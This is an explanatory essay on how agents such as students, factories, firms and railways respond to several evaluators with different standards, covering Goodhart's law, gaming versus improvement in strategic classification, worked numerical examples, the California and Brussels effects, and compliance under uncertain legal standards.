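# How agents behave when several evaluators judge them by different standards

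## What evaluators, standards and gaming are

People, firms and computer systems often have to satisfy more than one evaluator. A doctoral candidate answers to several examiners, a factory may see a different safety inspector each year, and a company that issues bonds may need ratings from two or three agencies. These evaluators rarely agree on what is good enough. Decision theory, game theory, law and economics, and moral philosophy all bear on how the agent being judged responds. It may satisfy the most demanding evaluator, meet only a lower standard, find a way to look good without being good, or seek a more lenient evaluator. These fields use different vocabulary, so this section first defines a few terms.

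The *agent* is the party being judged. An *evaluator* is anyone or anything whose verdict affects the agent's payoff, such as a judge, an inspector, a rating agency, a regulator or a computer model that assigns scores. Each evaluator applies a *standard*, the rule that determines which behaviour passes or how many points it earns. An evaluator's *acceptance region* is the set of all behaviours it would pass. If a swimming examiner passes everyone who swims 200 metres in under five minutes, the acceptance region contains every 200-metre swim under that time, and a swimmer who takes 4:59 gets the same certificate as one who takes 3:00. A swimmer who wants only the certificate has no reason to train for the faster time.

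Evaluators can rarely observe the quality they care about. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this problem with an agent who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see how the agent divides it and must judge only by certain features, each of which rises with the effort put into some of the actions. A feature used this way is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the quality the evaluator cares about, as a test score stands in for learning or a credit score for the likelihood that a borrower will repay.

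### Goodhart's law

Proxies tend to get worse with use, which is usually called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart spoke at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference about the then-new practice of setting targets for the money supply. He remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

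Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's. His concerned an inference that fails once a government changes the rules, whereas hers covers anyone who has a target to meet. In that respect it is closer to the work of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who studied how people exploit the numbers by which others judge them. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell seems to have made the point before Goodhart.

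In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this happens. Garrabrant gave a basketball example of each in *New paper* (2018), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research nonprofit.

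- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- *Extremal*: at extreme values the proxy and the goal may no longer go together as they did in the ordinary range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
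- *Causal*: a correlation need not mean that raising the proxy raises the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with aims of its own learns what the proxy is and adapts to it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional effects are unavoidable with any inexact measure, even when nobody tries to deceive the evaluator. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and random error, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate who scores 10 then has an expected quality of 5. An evaluator who admits only top scorers will find that their quality is, on average, lower than their scores.

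The adversarial variant is the only one that requires a second party, so it bears most directly on agents who seek approval. Such an agent need not be hostile to the evaluator and may simply want the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the case in which the evaluator's own reward creates the problem. They name it after a story from colonial India, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, in which the British authorities offered money for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

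### Gaming and improvement

Agents can respond to a measure without spoiling it. A student who learns the material because there will be a test is responding to a proxy in the way the teacher wants. An agent can raise a proxy by raising the quality it stands for, which is *improvement*, or without raising that quality, which is *gaming*.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a teacher who grades on a test and on homework. The student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only the test counts, cheating adds 3 points an hour to the grade and study adds 2, so a student who cares only about the grade cheats. If each mark counts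 for half, study still adds 2 points an hour, but cheating or looking up answers adds only 1.5, so the same student studies. The teacher's choice of weights therefore determines whether this student games the grade or improves.

Researchers differ on what counts as gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early formal treatment, uses the word only for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan count cheating among the things an evaluator has to worry about. The wider usage, which includes cheating, seems more convenient here because the evaluator gets a misleading score either way.

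A more exact definition comes from Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. In their model people learn the decision rule, weigh the benefit of a better verdict against the cost of changing their features, and adapt accordingly. Write Y for true quality and f for the rule. The improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = (average Y after people have adapted to f) − (average Y before).

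Miller and colleagues define a rule as giving an incentive to improve if I(f) is positive, and an incentive to game otherwise. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get the job improve. If skilled engineers simply enjoy contributing, the extra contributions don't change anyone's skill. Contributions and skill would be correlated in either case, so the company may not be able to tell from its records of past applicants which explanation is true. Miller and colleagues prove that, in general, designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as discovering what causes what.

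Miller and colleagues show that an evaluator need not use only proxies that cause the quality in question, because costs matter too. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a restaurant that wants a higher place on a review site. Good reviews do not make the food good, and the owner can buy fake ones. But if cooking better is the cheaper way to get good reviews, the owner will do that, and ranking restaurants by their reviews will have improved the food. A similar comparison determines what agents do in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), where they face a series of evaluations. Agents who find improving easier than gaming never game, and those who find gaming easier never improve.

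Many models of gaming and improvement assume that somebody can say in advance which changes count as improvement, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that this requires knowledge of the field that is often unavailable in practice. Calling a change improvement or gaming is also a judgement, usually the evaluator's. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare risk score that depends partly on whether a family has used food stamps or public housing. A family that avoids these services to keep its score low makes its record look better without making its children any safer. This fits the definition of gaming, but it would be odd to blame the family, and the agency presumably does not want families to go without help.

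### Nested and conflicting standards

An agent with one evaluator has a fairly simple decision to make, which is whether passing is worth the effort. With several evaluators, the decision also depends on how the standards relate to each other, how the verdicts combine into a payoff, and who chooses the evaluator.

Standards are *nested* when whatever passes a stricter one also passes every laxer one. Minimum requirements on a single quantity are always nested. For example, a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes also satisfies an inspector who asks for 30. Two standards are *conflicting* when each passes something the other rejects, so neither is stricter. If one editor wants articles of at least 2,000 words and another wants at most 2,500, their standards conflict, but an article of 2,200 words satisfies both. If the second editor lowers the limit to 1,500, no article can satisfy both. Standards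 can also conflict without making opposed demands, because evaluators look at different things. For example, a noise inspector and a fumes inspector will each pass some machines that the other rejects.

Manheim gives the example of a committee whose members have different and perhaps incompatible goals, so there may be no single metric that tracks what all of them want. Education has the same problem on a larger scale. Schools are supposed to produce employable adults, curious minds, informed citizens and satisfied people, and a school that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

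### Combination rules and the choice of evaluator

The *combination rule* specifies how the evaluators' verdicts determine the agent's payoff. Four rules cover most cases. In the table, V is the value of approval to the agent before subtracting the cost of its behaviour.

| Combination rule | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| All must pass | V if every evaluator passes the behaviour, otherwise nothing |
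| Any one suffices | V if at least one evaluator passes it, otherwise nothing |
| One evaluator drawn by chance | V with a probability equal to the combined chances of drawing an evaluator who would pass it |
| Scores added | A payoff that rises with the weighted sum of the scores, or V if the sum reaches a cut-off |

Researchers who study examinations call a rule *conjunctive* if candidates must pass every part, *disjunctive* if passing any one part is enough, and *compensatory* if scores are added, because a strong result in one part then makes up for a weak one elsewhere. Real institutions mix these rules. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed an assessment at Heidelberg's medical faculty. It was conjunctive overall, because students had to pass two written papers and a practical examination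 separately. But students could repeat each part twice and needed to pass only one of the three attempts, which made each part disjunctive.

Möltner and colleagues estimated that, with repeat attempts allowed, only about half of the students who fell short of the minimum requirements would fail overall. The estimate assumes that students learn nothing between attempts, which is probably too pessimistic. If an examiner wrongly passes an unfit candidate one time in ten, that candidate has about a 27% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. Requiring several passes shifts the errors in the opposite direction, because a competent candidate then has more chances to fail by bad luck.

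When an evaluator is drawn at random, the agent must choose its behaviour before it knows whose standard will apply. Some evaluators create this uncertainty on purpose. Manheim lists randomisation and secrecy among the ways to stop people from manipulating a metric.

An agent may choose its own evaluator, or the choice may be left to chance or a third party, as when a court assigns a judge to a case. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a school that offers several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the route they find easiest, or none if every route takes more effort than the diploma is worth, and the easiest route may or may not leave the student qualified for a job. An agent that can choose freely among evaluators and knows their standards is in the same position as one that needs approval from only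 one evaluator, no matter which. This is *evaluator shopping*, and it gives evaluators who depend on agents for business a reason to loosen their standards.

### A factory and three inspectors

A numerical example makes these distinctions clearer. A factory chooses a level of care x between 0 and 100, at a cost of x²/100. Approval is worth 100 to it, in the same units. Three inspectors each require a minimum level of care.

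| Inspector | Minimum care | Cost of meeting it | Probability, if chance draws the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Middling | 60 | 36 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 80 | 64 | 0.2 |

The inspectors observe care directly and make no mistakes, so the factory cannot game them and only has to decide how careful to be. Their standards are nested, since all three set a minimum on the same quantity. Care also becomes more expensive as the level rises. Going from 40 to 60 costs 20, while going from 60 to 80 costs 28. A factory at 80 would pass every inspector, but whether going from 60 to 80 is worth the cost depends on the combination rule.

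## When meeting the strictest standard suffices, and when it pays

Because the three inspectors' standards are nested, a factory at care 80 wins approval under any combination rule, but 80 may not be its best choice. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. If care cost nothing, 80 would dominate every lower level. Because care does cost something, whether 80 is better than a lower level depends on which inspector decides. The table shows the factory's payoff (100 for approval, minus the cost of care) if a single inspector's verdict turns out to count.

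| Level of care | Lenient inspector decides | Middling inspector decides | Strict inspector decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84 | −16 | −16 |
| 60 | 64 | 64 | −36 |
| 80 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Level 80 is the best choice if the strict inspector decides and the worst of the three if the lenient one does. The levels in between are not worth considering, because a factory at 70 passes the same inspectors as one at 60 and pays 13 more.

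### The factory under four combination rules

The factory's payoffs differ under each combination rule. For the last column, suppose each inspector who passes the factory pays it a third of the prize.

| Level of care | All must pass | Any one suffices | Random draw | A third of the prize per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −16 | **84** | 14 | 17.3 |
| 60 | −36 | 64 | **44** | 30.7 |
| 80 | **36** | 36 | 36 | **36** |

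Meeting the strictest standard earns the factory 36 under every rule. The rules differ only in what it could earn by doing less. When all three inspectors must pass it, lower levels still cost something but earn nothing, so the factory chooses 80. It would give up if approval were worth less than 64. The agents in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) likewise move only to points that cost less than a pass is worth. When any one pass suffices, the factory meets only the lenient inspector's standard and earns 84.

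The random draw takes slightly more work. Write T for the threshold of whichever inspector comes, V for the value of approval and c(x) for the cost of care x. The factory chooses x to maximise

V × P(T ≤ x) − c(x).

At 60 it passes with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is 80 − 36 = 44. Going to 80 would raise the probability by 0.2, which is worth 20, but cost another 28. Meeting the strict standard is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of facing the strict inspector exceeds 28/100 = 0.28.

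This also explains the last column. Paying a third of the prize per pass gives the same average payoff as a draw in which each inspector has a one-in-three chance of coming. One third is more than 0.28, so the factory goes to 80.

More generally, the strictest threshold s is the best choice if, for every lower level x,

V × P(x < T ≤ s) > c(s) − c(x).

A higher level is worthwhile only if the prize times the chance of drawing an evaluator who would reject the lower level exceeds the extra cost. This must hold against every lower level, not just the next one down. If the lenient, middling and strict inspectors had probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the strict inspector's probability would exceed the required 0.28, but the payoffs at 40, 60 and 80 would be 44, 34 and 36, so the factory would stop at 40. Raising the prize has the same effect as making the strict inspector more likely. With the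 original probabilities, the factory would go to 80 if approval were worth more than 140.

This assumes that the factory cares about its average payoff. At 60, it fails one time in five and then loses 36. A factory that judged each level by its worst possible outcome would choose 80, which guarantees a gain of 36.

### Agents who have to guess the standard

The same calculation appears in work on strategic classification, the study of agents who adapt to the rules that classify them. Most of that work assumes that agents know the rule exactly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that they share a prior, meaning a probability for each rule the evaluator might be using. Each agent maximises its probability of passing minus the cost of changing its features. The evaluator has already chosen one rule, but because the agents don't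 know which, they face the same problem as a factory waiting for a random inspector.

When the candidate rules are thresholds on a single scale, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent either stays where it is or moves exactly to one of the thresholds. With 20 nested thresholds, it has at most 21 options to compare. Without nesting, the problem can be much harder, because the agent may have to consider every set of evaluators it could satisfy, and 20 evaluators make about a million sets. They also prove that an agent that finds the easiest way to satisfy one set after another cannot, in general, avoid a search that grows exponentially with the number of evaluators.

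How far agents go depends on how widely the possible thresholds are spread. Suppose each extra point on a test takes a candidate one unit of effort, and passing is worth 20 units. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 70, each point in that range adds a tenth to the probability of passing, which is worth 2 units. Every candidate who starts between 50 and 70 therefore raises their score to 70, the strictest possible threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 90, each point adds only a thirtieth, worth about 0.67 units, so nobody raises their score. This all-or-nothing result depends on each point taking the same effort. The factory can stop at an intermediate level of care because each further increase costs it more than the last.

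An evaluator can exploit this by not announcing its cut-off. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, here with the numbers multiplied by 100, candidates' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, only those at 190 or above are qualified, and passing is worth 100 points of effort. The evaluator uses a cut-off of 200. If it announces this, everyone above 100 climbs to 200 and passes, so the evaluator judges only 55% of candidates correctly. Suppose instead that it stays silent, and candidates think the cut-off is 180 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. Going from 180 to 200 takes 20 points of effort but adds only 10 to the expected benefit, so most candidates who move stop at 180 and fail. Only those who start above 190 need fewer than 10 points to reach 200, so they do, and pass. The evaluator then judges everyone correctly.

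The example works because candidates think the true cut-off is unlikely. People who take the same test year after year would probably learn it. Secrecy can also hurt qualified people. Cohen and colleagues show that if an evaluator wants only to avoid failing qualified candidates, no policy is better than revealing its rule. If it wants only to avoid passing unqualified ones, revealing nothing is at least as good as revealing everything.

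Some evaluators draw their standard at random. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the evaluator publishes a distribution of rules and commits to drawing one from it. For simple cost functions and a single feature, every agent shows its true features under the most efficient distribution. This resembles the test with the widely spread cut-off, where an extra point raises the probability of passing too little to be worth the effort. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed rule and sometimes better, since agents do not know which rule to game.

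### Why the strictest evaluator has to be plausible

The advice to satisfy the strictest evaluator makes sense only if it means the *strictest plausible evaluator*, the most demanding one the agent thinks likely enough to take into account. An agent judged by three inspectors can easily tell which is the strictest, but many agents have no such short list. A doctoral candidate can imagine an examiner who would want another year of experiments, and then one who would want two. Someone could conceivably reject even the most careful work, so either there is no strictest imaginable judge or nobody could satisfy that judge.

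An agent can decide which evaluators are plausible by weighting each one by its probability, as the factory does in the random draw. This works even if the list of imaginable evaluators is infinite. Satisfying all the evaluators whose standards are above a given level gains the factory at most V times their combined probability. That product shrinks towards zero as the level rises, while each further point of care costs the factory more than the one before.

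A judge whose standard is too strict to be worth meeting can still make the agent try less. Suppose the factory thinks there may be a fourth inspector who demands care 100. Meeting that demand costs 100, which is the whole prize, so the factory never tries. But the more likely it thinks this inspector is, the less it expects to gain by satisfying the other three. Once that probability exceeds 0.55, with the other three keeping their relative chances, even level 60 loses money on average and the factory takes no care. Cohen and colleagues use a similar effect in one of their proofs. They add thresholds far out of reach for most agents, which reduces the probability that agents give to the reachable threshold, so fewer of them move to it.

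The simpler alternative is to use a cut-off, where the agent ignores evaluators below some probability and satisfies the strictest of the rest. It then needs only a rough idea of who is likely to judge it, which is often all it has. But it can choose a bad cut-off. If the factory ignores inspectors with less than a 10% chance, it still counts the strict one, so it goes to 80 and earns 8 less than it could have. If it ignores those with less than a 25% chance, it stops at 60. The right cut-off for this factory is 28%, which depends on the prize and the costs and would be wrong for most other decisions.

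The cut-off should also apply to the combined chance of meeting a stricter evaluator. Suppose that ten inspectors, each with a 2% chance of coming, demand levels from 71 to 80. A factory that ignores every inspector with less than a 5% chance of coming will ignore all ten. If it operates at level 60, it will fail one visit in five.

### Gaming the last 20 points

So far the inspectors have observed care directly. Suppose instead that they see only a score, which the factory can raise without taking more care, for example by tidying its records before a visit, at a cost of 1.2 per point. If care at level x costs x²/100, the next point of care costs about x/50, which is less than 1.2 below level 60 and more than 1.2 above it. The factory therefore takes more care up to level 60 and gets any further points by gaming the score.

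A score of 80 now costs 60, with 36 for real care and 24 for the 20 gamed points, compared with 64 for reaching it honestly. Whenever the factory aims for 80, the strict standard yields no more real care than the middling one. Aiming for 80 also becomes easier to justify, because the step up from 60 now costs 24. Under the random draw, that step is worthwhile once the strict inspector's probability exceeds 0.24. At a probability of 0.25, the factory would satisfy the strict inspector only because it could game the score.

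Cheaper gaming makes this worse. If gaming costs 0.8 per point, the factory stops improving at 40 and games the rest, so a score of 80 costs 16 + 32 = 48. With the original probabilities, its expected payoffs at scores of 40, 60 and 80 are 14, 48 and 52, so it chooses 80. It passes all three inspectors with a real care level of 40, whereas without gaming it would have chosen 60 and failed the strict one.

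A similar mixture appears in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), for a different reason. In its model, each action has a constant unit cost and gaming always costs less than improvement, so an agent who faced a single test would only game. But the agents face repeated tests and keep part of what they learn. If an agent values the next round at a fraction β of the present one and retains a fraction γ of its skill, the long-run cost of a unit of improvement falls from c⁺ to (1 − βγ)c⁺. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, that is 28% of the original cost.

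In this model, passing also raises an agent's skill, as when a student who did well on one exam gets more attention from the teacher. When the threshold is low enough for this boost to outweigh what the agent forgets, Huang and colleagues find that, under some conditions on rewards and costs, weaker agents improve up to a certain point and game the rest of the way. At higher thresholds, agents no longer mix the two. In a middle range, those closest to the threshold improve, those farther away game, and the farthest do nothing. Above that range nobody improves, and agents who are close enough to pass do so by gaming. As in the factory, a standard can be strict enough that making it stricter adds only gaming.

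Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, reach the opposite conclusion about agents near the threshold. In their model, gaming and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise the score by an uncertain amount. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Agents just below the threshold need only a small rise, so they choose gaming, which will probably work, over improvement, which is more reliable but not worth the extra cost. Agents farther below improve, provided that improvement is affordable.

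This changes the effect of a stricter standard. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare a firm that anticipates gaming with one that does not. Under fairly restrictive assumptions about scores and the effects of each action, the firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold. If people have the means to improve, this firm gets more improvement from both the qualified and the unqualified. It also drives more qualified people to game, because they now fall short. The higher threshold helps because it leaves people far enough below it that gaming is unreliable. The factory's gaming works at any distance, at the same cost per point, so a higher threshold has no such effect on it.

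### One product for several markets

A manufacturer that sells in several jurisdictions needs approval from the regulator in each, and each approval lets it sell only in that jurisdiction. This is close to the rule in which each pass earns part of the prize, except that the manufacturer can offer each regulator a different product.

Suppose that a firm sells in a strict market and a lax one, and that the rules are nested, so a product built for the strict market is legal in both. A second, cheaper version for the lax market saves s on each of the n units sold there. It also costs a fixed amount F to design, certify and produce separately. A single version built to the strict rule is cheaper when

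F > n × s.

Suppose a carmaker builds every car to the strictest standard, and a second version for the lax market would save it 200 per car but require 30 million to set up. If it sells 100,000 cars in the lax market, the second version isn't worth building, because it saves only 20 million. At 200,000 cars it saves 40 million, so the firm builds it. The firm could also leave the strict market and sell only the lax version. If building both versions isn't worthwhile, the firm will stay in the strict market as long as its profit there exceeds the total it would save on cars for the lax market by leaving.

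The spread of strict rules in this way is usually called the *California effect*, after the last chapter of Vogel's *Trading up* (1995). Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, writes that California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules, that firms must meet those rules to sell there, and that economies of scale give those firms a reason to build everything to the same standard. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, objects that Vogel described a different effect, in which strict rules in some places gave firms a reason to lobby for similar rules in others. On his reading, Vogel never suggested that Californian rules changed the design of cars sold in states without such rules.

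Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gave the European version its name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she set out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet for its rules to spread through markets alone:

- It has a large consumer market, so that few firms can afford to leave.
- It has the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules.
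- It has the political will to make them strict.
- It regulates targets that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go elsewhere.
- Firms find it impractical or unprofitable to divide their production between standards, which she calls *non-divisibility*.

The last condition matters most, and Bradford gives several reasons why it may hold. The law may rule out division, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. The technology may make it hard to separate one market's service from another's. Or a second version may be possible but too expensive because it loses economies of scale. The legal and technical reasons amount to a very large F, so only the economic one requires comparing F with n × s. Some firms also choose a single standard for the sake of their brand, even when two would be cheaper.

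Frankenreiter argues for keeping that last group separate. A firm that applies strict rules everywhere because customers will pay for them makes nobody worse off, but one that does so only because a second version costs too much may be selling people in the lax market something neither they nor the firm would have chosen.

### Evidence for the California and Brussels effects

Bradford distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which firms follow the strict rule everywhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt it. The evidence for the de jure effect seems stronger. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found that developing countries that exported more cars to stricter markets tended to have stricter emission rules at home, which is consistent with standards rising through trade. Franckx, reviewing research on car emission standards, calls the evidence for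 this link relatively strong. But it is a correlation, and it would look much the same if exporters lobbied for the rules, as in Frankenreiter's reading of Vogel, or if governments copied them unprompted.

The effect may not reach far beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what pollution control cost in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Their measure covers pollution control in general, so their result is weak evidence about cars in particular.

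The inequality describes the de facto effect, which people often take for granted. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach*, for example, asserts that many firms have found it cheaper to follow EU rules worldwide than to run separate regimes. The standard case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, including in the United States, where the law did not require it.

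Frankenreiter checked whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted compliant policies for everyone. Most of those that made changes to comply took active steps to exclude Americans from at least some of the new protections. In an article for ProMarket, he called Google and Facebook outliers. Similarly, the website I Am Not The Product reports secondhand that about a quarter of globally popular sites show cookie banners everywhere, a quarter show them nowhere and half show them selectively.

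Some firms may protect Americans better than their privacy policies promise, and outsiders usually cannot observe what firms do in practice. Still, this is a poor result for a field in which Bradford expected technology to make division difficult. A likely explanation is that F is small, because a website can show different terms to visitors from different countries for much less than it costs a carmaker to build two engines.

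European-style privacy laws have spread anyway. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical piece from an American think tank, cites a study that found strong signs of European standards in other countries' privacy laws, as governments sought market access and political favour. ITIF objects that the people affected had no democratic say. If the study is right, governments copied the GDPR even though most websites in Frankenreiter's sample did not voluntarily apply it worldwide. This fits poorly with Bradford's account in *Exporting Standards*, in which firms usually adjust first and legislators follow.

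*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) extended Bradford's framework to the EU's planned AI rules and asked whether they would change products sold elsewhere. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* warns that the effect could weaken in technology if EU lawmakers rely on it too confidently and regulate badly. The inequality suggests one way this could happen. Each costly requirement raises s, the saving on every unit built to a laxer rule, and if s rises far enough, firms will build a second version or leave the EU market.

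## How uncertainty about the standard leads to overcompliance or undercompliance

The factory knows exactly what each inspector demands and is unsure only which one will come. Legal standards are often less clear. The law may require a driver to take "reasonable" care, or a company to transfer "substantially all" its assets, and a judge decides afterwards what those words required. An agent that has to act before then may take more care than is best overall for everyone affected, which is *overcompliance*, or less, which is *undercompliance*.

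In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when uncertainty leads to overcompliance and when it leads to undercompliance. Later writers usually refer to them as Craswell and Calfee because a 1986 journal article lists their names in that order.

### A railway that has to guess the rule

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of risk that the railway creates. It can raise x by running more trains or by spending less on spark arresters. Low x therefore means more care, whereas in the factory example high x did. The railway gains B(x), and other people bear an expected harm of L(x). The best level for everyone together, x\*, is where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit:

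B′(x\*) = L′(x\*).

The court allows risk up to some level z and makes the railway pay if its risk x is above z. If the railway knows that z equals x\*, it chooses exactly x\*. It has no reason to stay below that level, since it pays nothing up to the limit, and if it went higher it would have to pay for all the extra harm, which exceeds the extra benefit.

Now suppose that the railway learns z only after it has acted. Write F(x) for the probability that z turns out to be lower than x, which is also the probability that the court holds the railway liable. Under *full damages*, a liable railway pays for all the harm, L(x), so it maximises

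P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The slope of P at x\* shows which way the railway will move. Since B′ equals L′ there, the slope is

P′(x\*) = [1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*).

The first term is positive and pushes the railway towards too little care, because it will escape liability with probability 1 − F and so disregards that share of the extra harm. The second term is negative and pushes towards too much care, because a slightly lower x makes the railway a little less likely to have to pay the whole of L, which includes harm that the most law-abiding railway would also have caused. If the second term is larger in magnitude, the railway overcomplies.

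According to Calfee and Craswell, economists studying deterrence had usually missed the second term, apparently because they assumed that the chance of punishment depends on how hard the authorities look, not on how badly the offender behaves.

Under *incremental damages*, the railway pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, L(x) − L(z). A railway that just misses the standard then owes almost nothing, and it gains little by lowering its chance of a narrow miss. The second term disappears, leaving

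P′(x\*) = [1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*),

which is never negative. Incremental damages can produce undercompliance but not overcompliance.

Courts have made some defendants pay for all the harm they caused and others only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused. When everyone knows how much harm the defendant would have caused by obeying the law, the defendant can argue that its violation caused only the excess. When the defendant's conduct changes the probability of an accident, nobody can say which accidents careful conduct would have prevented, and the common law sometimes makes a negligent defendant pay for all of them.

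### Numbers for the railway

Let B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. Then B′ = 10 − x and L′ = x, so the best level is x\* = 5, where the expected harm is 12.5. Suppose the railway thinks that the court's standard is normally distributed around 5, so the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Then F(5) = 0.5. The height of the normal curve at its centre is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation σ, which gives a slope under full damages of roughly

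P′(5) = 2.5 − 5/σ.

This is negative when σ is below about 2 and positive above that. The table gives the railway's best choice of x for several values of σ.

| Standard deviation | Choice under full damages | Choice under incremental damages | Chance of satisfying the court under full damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 66% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 50% |
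| 3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 46% |

With full damages and a moderately vague standard, the railway takes more care than it should because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of a large bill. This happens even though the railway considers only its average payoff. When the standard is very vague, the railway takes too little care because the same extra care hardly changes that chance.

The court's errors in this example are symmetric, but they still distort the railway's choice. Calfee and Craswell make this point against earlier writers who had suggested that only biased errors would matter. They also show that overcompliance is likely when the activity causes a lot of harm even at its best level, because the railway then has a large bill to avoid. If the activity carries almost no risk at that level, the bill is small and undercompliance is more likely.

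A common recommendation in the economics of law is to divide the damages by the probability of punishment. At x\* that probability is one half, so the court would double the damages. Doubling works with incremental damages, and the railway chooses 5. With full damages, doubling makes overcompliance worse when σ is 1. The correct multiplier in that case is about 0.67, so the court should charge the railway a third less than the harm it caused. When σ is 3, the correct multiplier is 1.2.

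The court could also change the standard. With σ = 1 and full damages, raising the average permitted risk from 5 to 6 raises the railway's chosen risk from 4.6 to 5.2. Calfee and Craswell show that behaviour usually shifts in the same direction as the standard, but by less. They add that little is known about how changing the wording of a standard alters what people expect from a court.

So a risk-neutral agent sometimes has good reason to follow a conservative reading of the rule. This requires a penalty that jumps at the threshold and a standard precise enough that extra care meaningfully reduces the chance of a penalty. The factory faces such a jump because it loses the same 100 whether it misses an inspector's threshold by one point or by twenty.

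### Agents with different costs of care

Precautions may cost one railway much less than another. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) model people whose costs differ in this way but who all face a single standard of reasonable care, set at the level that suits someone with average costs. When everyone knows the standard, most people take exactly the care it requires. In their main example, only people whose costs exceed four times the average choose not to meet it, which is fewer than one in twenty under the assumed distribution of costs. People with low costs have no reason to take more care than the standard requires.

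Uncertainty about the standard leads agents with low costs to take more care than the expected standard and agents with high costs to take less, which is roughly what an ideal rule would require of each. As the standard becomes vaguer, the total cost of accidents and care in the example first rises, then falls almost to the ideal level, then rises again.

However, the useful amount of vagueness seems rather large. In the example, care follows the ideal fairly closely when the standard has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the standard is normally distributed, it is then below zero about 16% of the time, so a person who took no care would have about a 16% chance of satisfying the court, and few real standards are that loose.

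Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also give a reason why people disagree about the strictest plausible reading. Someone who knows that the law requires reasonable care, but not how hard care is for other people, can sensibly use their own experience as evidence. The easier they find it, the easier they will think it is for most people, and the more care they will expect courts to require.

### The chance of satisfying the court

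We can call the railway's choice overcompliance only if we know that 5 is best for everyone. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that we often don't know what is best. For instance, US tax law treats some company reorganisations favourably only if the company transfers "substantially all" of its assets, and nobody has a theory of the socially best percentage. He proposes judging a choice by the probability that the authorities would accept it, as lawyers already do when they advise clients.

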